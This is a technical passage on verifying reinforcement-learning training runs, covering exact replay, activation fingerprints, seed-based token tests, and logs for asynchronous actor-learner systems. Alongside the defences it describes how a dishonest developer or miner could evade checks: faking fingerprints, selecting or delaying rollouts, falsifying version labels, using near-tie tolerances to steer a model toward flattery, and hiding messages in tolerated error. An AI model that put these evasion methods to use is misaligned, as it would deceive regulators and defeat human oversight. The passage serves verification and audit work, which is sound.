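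They also built a trainer that uses the same kernels and constants as the engine. Over 100 training steps on the 8-billion-parameter model, it exactly reproduced the log-probability of every rollout token. With the standard engine and trainer, only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens matched. SGLang's deterministic mode with a batch-invariant trainer reached 9.9 to 63.9%. Per token, the whole training step took at most 4% longer than with standard software. In a second experiment on a smaller model, the overhead was 18%, mostly in training.

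In SGLang's deterministic mode, the random draw can depend on other requests in the batch. A seeded rollout changed in all 20 tests where another request used a different sampling method. Detent avoids this by refusing every request that doesn't use seeded sampling. A developer who served customers and generated rollouts on the same machines would have to separate the two.

Detent's guarantee holds for one model, one set of constants and one deployment, which includes the engine's version, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share each layer. The constants can affect the text. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers counted about 1.6 million permitted combinations of constants. Many of these may give identical bits, but a prover who could switch among the rest during a run could resample a batch without changing the seed. The prover should therefore commit to the constants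 and the sampling program before training.

The user also has to supply batch-invariant kernels, and a verifier should test for this. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that the results of 19 depended on the batch.

The rollouts in these tests were answers to mathematics problems, without tools. Xin and colleagues name reinforcement learning of agents as their next target. Agents build up very long texts over many turns, and a few often keep running after the rest have finished. That is when the engine most needs to split its sums among idle cores. Detent can do this without losing batch invariance, but the researchers have not yet reported a test on agents. The training program verl also has a deterministic mode, but verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* states that the mode works only for single-turn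 rollouts.

### The backward pass

Regenerating text requires only forward passes, but to replay the update, the verifier also has to repeat the backward pass. Some common kernels used there let many threads add to the same number in memory as each one finishes, and the order in which they finish can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab names the backward pass of attention as the main example in language models. A widely used alternative avoids the problem but needs 40% more arithmetic.

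In DeepSeek-V4, each core adds up its contributions in its own area of memory, and a final step combines these areas in a fixed order. The mixture-of-experts layers needed a separate solution because several GPUs write to the same area of memory at once. For these layers, the software works out the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU its own space.

Users can meet most of the requirements for exact regeneration by changing settings in existing software. To repeat whole GRPO runs, SGLang's developers replaced the trainer's attention kernel with an older version, made the GPUs always exchange data by the same method, and set the software to stop with an error if an operation had no deterministic version. The mode in verl only prints a warning and continues. A verifier should require the error, because a single unpredictable operation can make every later checkpoint differ.

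According to verl's documentation, deterministic mode usually reduces training throughput by 10 to 30%, and by much more if a reward model also has to be deterministic. The documentation recommends the mode only for debugging and research. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured smaller slowdowns for pre-training, which involves no sampling. Detent's figures suggest that sampling need not slow training much further, although its exact match was for log-probabilities, which come from the forward pass.

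### Replay on a different type of GPU

All these methods assume that the verifier uses the same type of GPU as the prover. An earlier paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), avoids this requirement for small models. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between their chips affect only the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

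Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's values match when they fall just either side of the midpoint between two rounded numbers. If both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding directions, and the auditor follows it. The log has to leave out values that are already close to a rounded number. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2 without the log, but an instruction to round down would make the auditor round to 1.

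With this method, training gave identical weights on three types of GPU. The researchers tested an image classifier with 23 million parameters and GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The logs grow with the amount of text. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, or 40 kilobytes per token. One round of INTELLECT-2's rollouts contains about 16 million tokens, so the logs would fill 640 gigabytes even for a model as small as GPT-2. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged directions per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones.

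A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU can also use the log to influence the result. The trainer can choose to round each value near a midpoint up or down, so 20 such values allow about a million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a different rounding can change a token and therefore the rest of the rollout. Coarser rounding removed all the ambiguous cases in their experiments but slowed training.

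### What exact replay gives a verifier

If replay is exact, the verifier needs no error tolerance, so a forger has none to exploit. The verifier hashes its own result and compares the hash with the one in the transcript. This would detect even the single-example replacements that Suliman and colleagues could sometimes hide within the error of an honest replay, as long as the replacement changed at least one bit of the weights. Regenerating the rollouts also catches false text in a group with equal rewards, which comparing weights would miss because such text leaves them unchanged.

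Exact hashes also make it easier to find where two accounts diverge. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare the two halves of the tree, pick the half that contains the first difference, and repeat. With 18,000 checkpoints, they can find the first step on which they disagree in about 15 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step.

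For exact replay, the verifier needs the prover's type of GPU and the same versions of the engine, the trainer and their libraries, and must split the model across GPUs in the same way. It may have to keep old machines and software working for years after the run. An honest prover can still fail the check, since one unrecorded setting can make every hash wrong. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove fraud. To reduce false alarms, the prover could replay a few steps on a second set of machines before the main run begins.

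Replies from live websites still have to come from the record. A regulator can probably meet the hardware requirement by renting the same GPUs or by supervising a replay in the developer's own data centre. A rival state may be unable to buy the chips and unwilling to trust the other side's machines, in which case it would have to use checks that tolerate small numerical differences.

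## Checking recorded rollouts without regenerating them

A verifier that lacks the prover's hardware and software can still test a recorded rollout by running the finished text through the declared model once. This check is much faster than generating the text again, and it tolerates the small numerical differences between types of GPU. Two reinforcement learning projects have used it on rollouts from strangers' computers, but both trusted the developer, which a regulator can't do.

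### One pass instead of thousands

A language model calculates the probabilities of the next token from all the tokens before it. During generation, the engine has to pick each token before it can start on the next, so a rollout of 4,000 tokens takes about 4,000 passes through the network, one after another. Once the text exists, the model can process all the positions side by side. The log-probability of a rollout $o$ for a prompt $q$ is a sum over its tokens,

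$$\log \pi(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})$$

and a single pass yields every term.

Checking a rollout in a single pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating it. Generation is slower because the GPU has to read the weights from memory for every new token, while the single pass reads them once for the whole text. Generating many rollouts together shares each read among them, which reduces the single pass's advantage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the single pass processes three to five times as many tokens per second. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues report checks up to 100 times faster than generation. That figure compares elapsed times rather than tokens per second, and a long rollout takes a long time to generate even when the GPU is working efficiently.

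A verifier that replays the update needs this pass anyway, because GRPO's ratio uses the probability of every token.

### Fingerprints of the activations

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last layer's list, the final hidden state, determines the logits. A computer that generates rollouts can save the final hidden states, and the verifier can compare them with those from its own pass. Saving all of them takes too much space. At 5,120 activations per token and 2 bytes per activation, one round of INTELLECT-2's rollouts would need about 168 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the model.

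*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 130 megabytes per round. It keeps only the 128 largest activations in each 32-token stretch and stores their positions and values as a polynomial. Suppose, for example, that the two largest activations are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. The line $y = 2x - 1$ passes through both points, so the worker sends only the coefficients 2 and −1. If the verifier's two largest activations are also at positions 3 and 7, the line gives 5 and 13, and the verifier checks that its own values are close to these. TOPLOC does the same with a polynomial through 128 points, using arithmetic in which a wrong position gives a meaningless value.

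The GRAIL sketch, from Templar Research's *grail-v0*, takes 4 bytes per token and works as follows:

1. For each token, the program picks the 32 activations with the largest absolute values.
2. It sorts each one into a numbered bucket from −15 to 15. The buckets get wider as the values grow, so a small numerical difference rarely moves a large activation into another bucket.
3. It multiplies each bucket number $b_i$ by a random whole number $r_i$ between −127 and 127 and adds up the results:

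$$s = r_1 b_1 + r_2 b_2 + \cdots + r_{32} b_{32}$$

The validator picks 16 positions in the rollout, recalculates the sketch at each, and accepts a difference of up to 50. The tolerance grows for later tokens, where more numerical error has built up.

A sketch can take 121,921 values. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them, so a random guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position. The chance of passing at all 16 is about 1 in $2^{148}$, which Templar Research describes as 148 bits of security. That figure is somewhat too high, because sums of random terms cluster around zero. Even if every bucket number were 15 or −15, a forger who always answered 0 would pass about 1.3% of the time at each position. This reduces the security to about 100 bits, which is still enough to make guessing infeasible.

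Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which records the activations' components along a few random directions. They tested it on a model whose operator had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory. Two tokens were enough to distinguish this model from the declared one almost perfectly. Activation-DiFR also needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

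Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects models with rounded weights, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses such small changes. When Karvonen's team fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints did reveal these changes. The fingerprints therefore contain enough information, but a verifier has to calibrate the test for each model.

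### What the deployed systems found

INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, was the first large test. Outside contributors' computers, called workers, produced TOPLOC fingerprints during generation, slowing it by about 1%. Trusted validators recalculated the activations, rewarded workers for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones.

Long answers take more compute to generate, so a worker could save money by stopping early. The validators therefore required each rollout either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end token that the declared model gave a probability above 0.1. This rule also rejects honest rollouts that happen to stop at an unlikely point.

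Another check looked for text from a smaller model. A model usually gives a probability near 1 to most of the tokens it samples. If a smaller model wrote the text, the declared model gives many of the tokens a probability near 0, so the validators looked for a second peak near 0 in the distribution of token probabilities.

Fingerprints alone are not enough, because they can show that a model processed a text without showing that it wrote the text. Templar Research learned this from its own deployment, the grail-v0 project, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts from paid participants, known as miners. Some miners wrote the text with a smaller model and then ran it through the correct model once to get valid fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens to include the answer, so that the model no longer had to reason its way to it. The fingerprints were genuine in both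 cases because the correct model had processed the text.

Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues confirm this. They generated text with the declared model but the wrong random seed, so the tokens differed from those the specification called for. Activation-DiFR could not reliably detect the wrong seed, even with 16 tokens, because a fingerprint carries no information about how the engine drew the tokens.

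Templar Research added a test of the probabilities that the declared model assigns to the recorded tokens. The 10th percentile of these probabilities was the most useful statistic, because it falls sharply when a smaller model has written the text. The validator calculates it for the whole rollout to catch a switched model, and separately for the beginning to catch an altered opening. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this test, so the validator penalizes a miner only if a significant share of the miner's sampled rollouts fail. A miner who fails the sketch test is immediately banned for about two hours.

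*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the successor to *grail-v0*, used the same sketch with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming tasks. The paper states that the sketch keeps miners from submitting rollouts from outdated checkpoints. There is some reason to doubt this, because the paper's main method relies on each update leaving most of the stored weights unchanged, so an outdated checkpoint may differ little from the current one. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is hard to detect with TOPLOC. A 100-bit barrier against guessing gives little assurance that a check can distinguish the declared model from one almost identical to it.

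### Reusing the random seed

Log-probability tests check whether a text is typical of the declared model, but a cheat can often make a text look typical. Karvonen and colleagues rounded Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, which made its text slightly less probable under the original model. They then lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.89, so that the model chose probable tokens more often and the average log-probability matched the original's. A detector based on that average did hardly better than chance.

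Their main method, Token-DiFR, asks a narrower question: would the declared model have picked this token with this seed? It relies on the sampling method described earlier, in which the engine adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the highest total. The verifier gets the logits from its single pass and recreates the random numbers from the seed. If $\hat t$ is the token with the verifier's highest total and $t^*$ is the recorded one, the score is

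$$\delta = \big(\ell[\hat t] + T g[\hat t]\big) - \big(\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*]\big)$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits, $g$ for the random numbers and $T$ for the temperature. The score is zero if the tokens agree. If rounding turns the totals of two tokens from 2.300 and 2.301 into 2.300 and 2.299, the verifier picks a different token from the prover, but the score is only 0.001. A token that someone inserted by hand might have a total of −3, which gives a score of 5.3. The verifier caps very high scores so that a few outliers do not dominate, then averages over many tokens.

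With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on about a million tokens per setting. The table shows results for the hardest case, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with honest runs from several GPU setups. The scores count only detectors that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

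| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Attention cache rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Differences between GPU setups hide the small change in temperature. But when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same engine as the provider, and divided the model the same way, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

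In another simulated fault, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the two most probable tokens at random. Averaging all the scores did not detect this on the 30-billion-parameter model, but counting only the most extreme scores gave perfect detection with 10,000 tokens. A verifier should therefore calculate several statistics from the same scores, which takes almost no extra compute once it has the logits.

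The wrong-seed result matters most for a reinforcement learning transcript, because a prover could resample rollouts with new seeds. Token-DiFR detects this substitution within about 100 tokens if the protocol fixes the seed and the verifier has the sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common method in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. To check rollouts generated this way, the verifier would need a record of how the engine arrived at each token.

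Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, adopted the same idea within weeks of releasing the model. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) reports that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or arbitrary text fed into the model, so the second version also recreates the random numbers. The company used it to collect four million samples from 1,253 GPUs for a dataset, not to train a model as the rollouts came in. According to *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), the system wrongly penalized workers 37 times, and a typical check used a twenty-fifth of the resources needed for the original generation. The announcement gives no estimate of how much cheating the system missed.

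### When the developer is the adversary

In these systems, the developer supplies the checkpoint, runs the validators and updates the weights on its own machines, so it only needs to check whether the workers did the assigned work. A regulator, however, faces a developer who controls both the workers and the training, and who may have written the record to mislead.

Fingerprints lose most of their value when a developer wants to hide something. They work better against a dishonest worker, who usually wants to save computation, because forging a fingerprint requires running the declared model, which removes much of the saving. A developer with something to hide already has the model and can accept the extra pass. It can run text from any source through the declared checkpoint once and record perfect fingerprints. The regulator learns little from them, since it can calculate the same activations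 from the weights and the text.

Newer protocols require the prover to commit to its fingerprints before the verifier requests any. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that an earlier scheme requested fingerprints only after the provider had answered its users, so the provider could serve them with a cheap model and answer the verifier's queries with the advertised one. The new protocol makes the provider commit to a fingerprint of every position beforehand, using a Merkle tree. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to a record of the whole computation and then opens a few random entries. These commitments keep a prover from tailoring its answers to the verifier's requests, but a developer could still run the declared model on text that came from elsewhere.

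**The seed test also works for a regulator, under two conditions.** If a text is what the declared checkpoint would have produced with the given seed, the regulator does not need to know which computer or model wrote it, because the training data are the same either way. But the seed has to come from the verifier's random value, as in exact replay, and the checkpoint has to be genuine. INTELLECT-2's validators could assume the checkpoint was genuine because the trainer had published the weights. A regulator has to replay the updates that led to the checkpoint, or at least a random sample of them.

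Tests of log-probabilities carry over less well, because a developer can sample many answers from the declared model and keep the ones it likes, and all of them will have typical probabilities. Token-DiFR detects this if the developer changed the seeds, but it cannot detect rollouts that the developer generated properly and then left out. The trainer in *grail-v0* receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use. It discards groups with equal rewards, ranks the others by reward per token and by how much their advantages vary, and trains on the top fraction. The project trusts its trainer, so the validators have no reason to check this selection, but it is one of the most important things for a regulator to check.

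**Penalties and averages suit systems with many workers.** In *grail-v0*, the trainer uses rollouts before the validators check them. Templar Research accepts this because a cheating miner can affect only one training window of about six minutes before it is caught. A developer controls every window, so this limit on the damage doesn't apply, and a regulator must rely on other penalties.

Averages over a large batch can also hide a few false rollouts. In a round of 4,096 rollouts, one foreign text would barely change the mean score, but if the verifier scored that text separately, a few hundred of its tokens would usually be enough to expose it. The regulator should therefore score each sampled rollout separately.

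Changes to a few tokens are harder to find. Even on matching GPUs, about one honestly generated token in 100,000 scored above 2.4 for the 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a round of INTELLECT-2 would contain about 160 such tokens, and a prover could hide some edits among them. Such edits can matter, since *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that participants in shared training can teach a model unwanted behaviour through altered rollouts that still earn a high reward.

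### How much freedom the tolerances leave

How much a prover can cheat undetected depends heavily on how closely the verifier's machines match the prover's. For the same Qwen3 model, 99.9% of honest scores on matching H200 GPUs were at most 0.01. When an A100 had generated the text, 1% of honest scores were 0.61 or higher, and 0.1% were above 4. A test that accepts honest provers with different GPUs has to allow scores this high.

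This allowance for rounding lets a prover pick either token wherever two are nearly tied, and the rest of the rollout then follows from that choice. If 2% of the tokens in a 4,000-token rollout are near-ties, the prover gets about 80 choices, or about $2^{80}$ possible versions.

The effect on training may still be modest. Consider again the developer who secretly wants a model that flatters its users. Suppose one token decides whether an answer flatters, and that this token is a near-tie in 2% of answers. Honest sampling would settle about half of these each way. The prover instead completes both versions and records a flattering one when the answer is correct and a plain one when it is wrong. The share of flattering answers rises from 25% to 26% among the correct answers and falls to 24% among the wrong ones. In the earlier example, the gradient equals half the difference between these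 shares:

$$\frac{0.26 - 0.24}{2} = 0.01$$

When the prover could keep any 8 answers out of 64, the gradient was 0.5. With tolerances, the prover would need about 2,200 steps instead of 44 to raise the share of flattering answers from 25% to 75%. This makes the attack about 50 times slower, but a patient developer could still carry it out. The verifier could look for near-ties that mostly go the same way if it knew which behaviour to look for.

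A server can also hide messages in the error that a check tolerates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a tampered server running this model could hide information in less than 0.5% of its output without being detected. This may be enough to smuggle out useful rollouts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, describes a developer who generates rollouts with an undeclared model on monitored servers and hides the best 1% of them in the tolerated error. Training can often manage with a small, well-chosen share of the rollouts, so the essay suggests reducing the hidden channel to less than 0.01% of the output, a limit 50 times lower than the 0.5% estimated above.

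*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that statistical tests can limit this freedom but never remove it. It proposes that the prover record one number for each pass, the count of requests the engine processed together. With that number and the same GPU type, software and settings, unmodified engines repeated the calculation exactly, except when using a few kernels for compressed models. The text of the other requests did not affect the result.

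Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of GPU on an ordinary processor. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered a complete forward pass. If the method works for much larger models at a reasonable speed, a verifier could check the logits bit for bit without owning the prover's chips, and the prover could no longer use near-ties to explain away mismatches.

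## Training that overlaps with data generation

To check a rollout, a verifier has to know which version of the policy generated it. This is often complicated in large runs, because some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights. A rollout may be several versions old when the training program uses it, and different parts of it may come from different versions. A verifier can replay such a run if it has a log of what each machine received, but the prover writes that log.

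### Actors and learners

In the simplest training program, all the GPUs generate a batch of rollouts, then all of them train on it. This wastes time, because rollouts vary greatly in length and the batch isn't complete until the longest one is finished. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) reports that the speed at which one GPU generated text with a 7-billion-parameter model grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128, so most of a GPU's capacity is idle once all but a few of its rollouts have finished. Adding GPUs gives diminishing returns, because each one then has fewer rollouts to work on.

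Developers of large runs therefore divide the machines into actors, which generate rollouts continuously, and learners, which update the weights and send them to the actors. Piché and colleagues trace this design to systems that learned to play video games. IMPALA (2018) kept an actor's weights fixed for a whole episode, while SEED RL (2019) changed them during one. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with 16 machines for training and 44 for generation, each with eight GPUs. A training step took about 25 minutes when the actors switched to new weights mid-rollout, and more than twice as long when they did not. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that switching mid-rollout made training up to four times faster on the same hardware.

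### One long rollout and four updates

Suppose that a run starts with version 1 of the weights and each update creates the next version.

1. The actors use version 1 to start one long rollout and many short ones. The learner makes update 1 from the short ones that finish first, which creates version 2. By then the long rollout has 1,000 tokens.
2. The actors pause, load version 2 and continue the long rollout where it stopped. The learner makes update 2 from other rollouts, which creates version 3. The long rollout now has 2,000 tokens.
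3. The actors load version 3 and finish the long rollout at 3,000 tokens. The learner is already busy with update 3, so the rollout waits in a buffer.
4. Update 3 has created version 4, and the learner now uses the long rollout for update 4. The first 1,000 tokens are three versions old, the next 1,000 are two versions old and the last 1,000 are one version old.

Researchers call this age staleness or policy lag. It can also arise when a single version generates each rollout. In INTELLECT-2, sending new weights to contributors around the world took 14 minutes on average, so Jaghouar and colleagues let them use weights from two rounds earlier. In *grail-v0*, miners generate rollouts during one six-minute window and the trainer uses them in the next. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each actor finishes its current batch before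 loading new weights. This makes verification easier because each rollout needs only one version label.

An actor that switches weights mid-rollout still holds intermediate results that the old weights produced for the earlier text. AReaL discards and recalculates them, according to the same paper. PipelineRL, Olmo 3 and the system in *Motif 3* (2026) keep them to save time. Piché and colleagues found that this made the text only slightly less typical of the newest weights. Keeping them matters more for a verifier, because token 1,500 of the long rollout then depends on both version 2 and what version 1 calculated for the first 1,000 tokens. A single pass over the whole text with version 2 would give different probabilities, so the verifier has to process the first 1,000 tokens with version 1, keep the results and continue with version 2.

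### Labels, order and discarded rollouts

The transcript therefore needs a version label for every token, or at least the positions where the weights changed. The Motif 3 software gives each rollout one label for the version that generated it and another for the learner step that may use it. A single version label is not enough if the weights change during the rollout. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a more complete record, which stores the model version and the tokens for every call to the policy. It stores tokens rather than only text because converting tokens to text and back can yield different ones.

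The transcript must also record the order in which the learner used the rollouts. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), each batch consists of the next rollouts to arrive, and the seeds don't determine the order of arrival.

Most systems discard rollouts that exceed an age limit. A dishonest prover can use this to select its training data without breaking the declared rule, by delaying the rollouts it doesn't want until they are too old. The optional filter in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) removes a whole group if one of its rollouts is too old, so delaying a single rollout would remove every rollout for the same prompt. Honest runs are also more likely to discard long rollouts, since these are more likely to exceed the limit. A verifier with a complete log of what the policy sampled can look for differences between discarded and kept rollouts that length doesn't explain.

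### The ratio that corrects for age

Old rollouts contain some tokens more often, and others less often, than the current policy would write them. Many training programs correct for this with an importance ratio, a form of the ratio in GRPO's objective:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_k(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}{\mu_{v(t)}(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the version the learner is updating, $v(t)$ is the version that generated token $t$, and $\mu_{v(t)}$ is the probability the actor assigned to the token when generating it. Suppose version 1 assigned a token in the long rollout a probability of 0.20 and version 4 assigns it 0.30. Version 4 would generate this token 1.5 times as often, so the ratio gives it a weight of 1.5.

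Now suppose that the transcript falsely attributes the token to version 3, which would have given it a probability of 0.28. The table shows how the label changes the token's coefficient in GRPO's gradient, with a clipping limit of 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1:

| Source of the old probability | Old probability | Ratio | Coefficient in a correct answer | Coefficient in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
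| Version 1 (true) | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Version 3 (false) | 0.28 | 1.07 | +1.07 | −1.07 |
| Version 4 (recalculated by the learner) | 0.30 | 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

When the token is in a correct answer, it contributes almost fully to the update under the false label, whereas clipping would keep it from contributing under the true label.

Honest developers sometimes use the wrong version too, because the one that generated a rollout may be gone by the time it is needed for training. In *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a program that used a later version's probabilities with one that kept old versions and looked up the exact values, limiting the gap between versions to three. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the exact values raised the average success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points on each of five sets of agent tasks. Labeling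 a rollout with the wrong version can therefore noticeably change the final model.

The last row of the table follows INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues calculated the old probabilities with the learner's weights at the start of each round, whichever version had generated the text. The ratio therefore started at 1 and measured only the changes during the round's eight updates. The calculation did not use a rollout's age, so a false version label would not change the update, and replaying the update would not reveal the false label. The verifier would have to check the text against the labelled version.

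For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues weighted each token by a ratio whose denominator was the probability the actor reported for that token. A prover could therefore change the update by reporting a false probability. The Motif 3 software keeps the ratio between 0.2 and 5, so a probability that is falsely low could give a token up to five times its normal weight. A verifier must recalculate these probabilities for the rollouts it samples.

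Ratios can also serve as weak evidence about the labels. If version $v$ really wrote a token, the average ratio over everything it might have written is 1:

$$\sum_o \mu_v(o)\,\frac{\pi_k(o)}{\mu_v(o)} = \sum_o \pi_k(o) = 1$$

Suppose the token in the example had only one alternative. With the true label, the average is 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1, and with the false label it is about 0.992. A few hundred tokens like this would be enough to detect the difference, but most tokens' probabilities change much less between versions. Discarding rollouts also shifts the average, so a deviation from 1 doesn't prove that a label is false.

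*RollVerify* uses the same ratios to test whether old text is still suitable for training, not whether the prover is honest. It decides how much of an unfinished rollout to trim based on how far the ratios are from 1. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on resumed rollouts without this filter reduced its average score on four mathematics tests from 57.3 to 45.9. With the filter, the score was 57.2, and training took 41% less GPU time than strictly on-policy training. But text from any source would pass if the prover recorded the new policy's probabilities as the original ones, because every ratio would be 1.

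### Replaying a logged schedule

A verifier can replay such a run without reproducing its unpredictable timing. Timing affects the learner's update only through what the learner received. An actor's text depends on the same inputs as any other rollout, plus the versions it loaded and the positions where it switched. If the log contains all of this, the verifier can redo each step at its own pace. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, argues more generally that asynchronous systems replay deterministically if a log supplies the random numbers and the values that each part used.

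Piché and colleagues did something similar to study their own method. They saved the weights after every update and later generated text while switching to the next saved version about every 64 tokens. A verifier could instead switch versions at the recorded positions.

Bit-for-bit replay may need a more detailed log. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tested recalculating log-probabilities for models that run the same layers several times. The results matched exactly in all 167 tests with real weights when the replay used the same batches, sequence of steps and kernels. They never matched when the replay used different kernels, or when it processed a rollout alone that had originally shared a batch. With batch-invariant kernels, the log would not need to record which rollouts shared a batch, but the verifier would still need the positions where the weights changed.

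To replay only part of a run, the verifier also needs the rollouts that were waiting to be used when the prover saved the checkpoint. Before saving a checkpoint, the system in *TeleChat to Xing4* stops issuing new tasks and finishes those already under way. It then stores the unused rollouts and their version labels along with the weights. A verifier can start from such a checkpoint without reconstructing half-finished rollouts.

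### Binding the log to an outside clock

A dishonest prover could try several schedules for the weight changes and submit the log of the one whose results it prefers. Moving a weight change by a few tokens can alter all the text that follows, even with the same seed. There are about 4.5 million ways to place two weight changes in a rollout of 3,000 tokens. Many would produce the same text, but the prover needs only a few that differ. All the rollouts on one machine switch weights during the same pause, so the verifier can at least check that the positions of the weight changes are consistent across those rollouts.

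Outside timestamps would limit this freedom. If the prover publishes a file's hash on a public ledger, it can later show that the file existed by then. In INTELLECT-2, every upload of rollouts triggered an event on a ledger, and the training machines published a hash of each checkpoint. Templar Research used a blockchain as the clock for *grail-v0*, with 30 blocks in each six-minute window. These systems used the records to coordinate their contributors, but a regulator could also require a hash of each batch and of the schedule.

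A timestamp sets only the latest time at which a file could have been created, but the verifier can also set the earliest time by supplying random values for the sampling seeds. If the verifier issues a new value only after the prover has committed to each new model version, the prover can't generate that version's text before receiving the value. A short deadline for publishing the rollouts would also limit how many schedules the prover could try, because each attempt requires generating the text again.

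Separating actors from learners gives the verifier another source of evidence, since weights and rollouts must travel between machines. Network taps like those proposed for zero-knowledge proofs could record the order and time of each transfer independently of the prover. The verifier could then tell that a rollout arrived late, but not whether the prover had delayed it on purpose. A stricter protocol could require actors to switch weights after a fixed number of tokens and learners to use rollouts in a fixed order. This would remove most of the prover's freedom, but fast machines would again have to wait for slow ones.

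### How old on-policy data may be

A rule about reinforcement learning that uses the term "on-policy" has to state a maximum age for the training data and how to measure it. The limit for Motif 3 was one update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that work with lags of 128 and 1,024.

The unit used to measure a rollout's age also matters. INTELLECT-2's two-round delay was 16 updates, because each round had eight. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues discarded rollouts generated by more than eight versions, a limit that does not count the time a finished rollout spends waiting. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age a rollout gains during generation from the age it gains in the buffer. The first token of the long rollout aged by two versions during generation and one in the buffer. A clear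 rule would count updates from the version that generated the oldest token to the version the learner is updating.

Age is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed. In one of Piché's runs, some tokens were about 50 updates old, yet by a standard measure the data were as close to on-policy as in a conventional run with eight updates per set of rollouts. *RollVerify* reports that training can suffer even when the data are recent. With age limited to one version, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.2 on a mathematics competition, compared with 29.4 for on-policy training. Limiting the average distance of the ratios from 1 raised the score to 29.9. But age is easier to check, because the verifier can read it from the log, whereas computing the ratios requires probabilities from two versions of the model.

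The right limit on the age of rollouts depends on the purpose of the rule. If a rule banned on-policy training and set a low limit, a developer could evade it by letting rollouts get slightly older than the limit. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose as quickly with a delay of up to four steps as with none. A ban would therefore need a high limit or need to cover off-policy training too. For a declared run that the developer wants certified, a low limit is better because the verifier needs fewer versions of the policy to check each batch.

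## The cost of spot-checking reinforcement learning

A large run contains too many rollouts and updates for a verifier to repeat them all, so the verifier has to check a random sample. A few thousand checks take very little compute and will very probably expose fraud that affects at least one rollout in a thousand. A single false update is much harder to catch, because random checks would have to cover nearly every step.

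### Operations and GPU time

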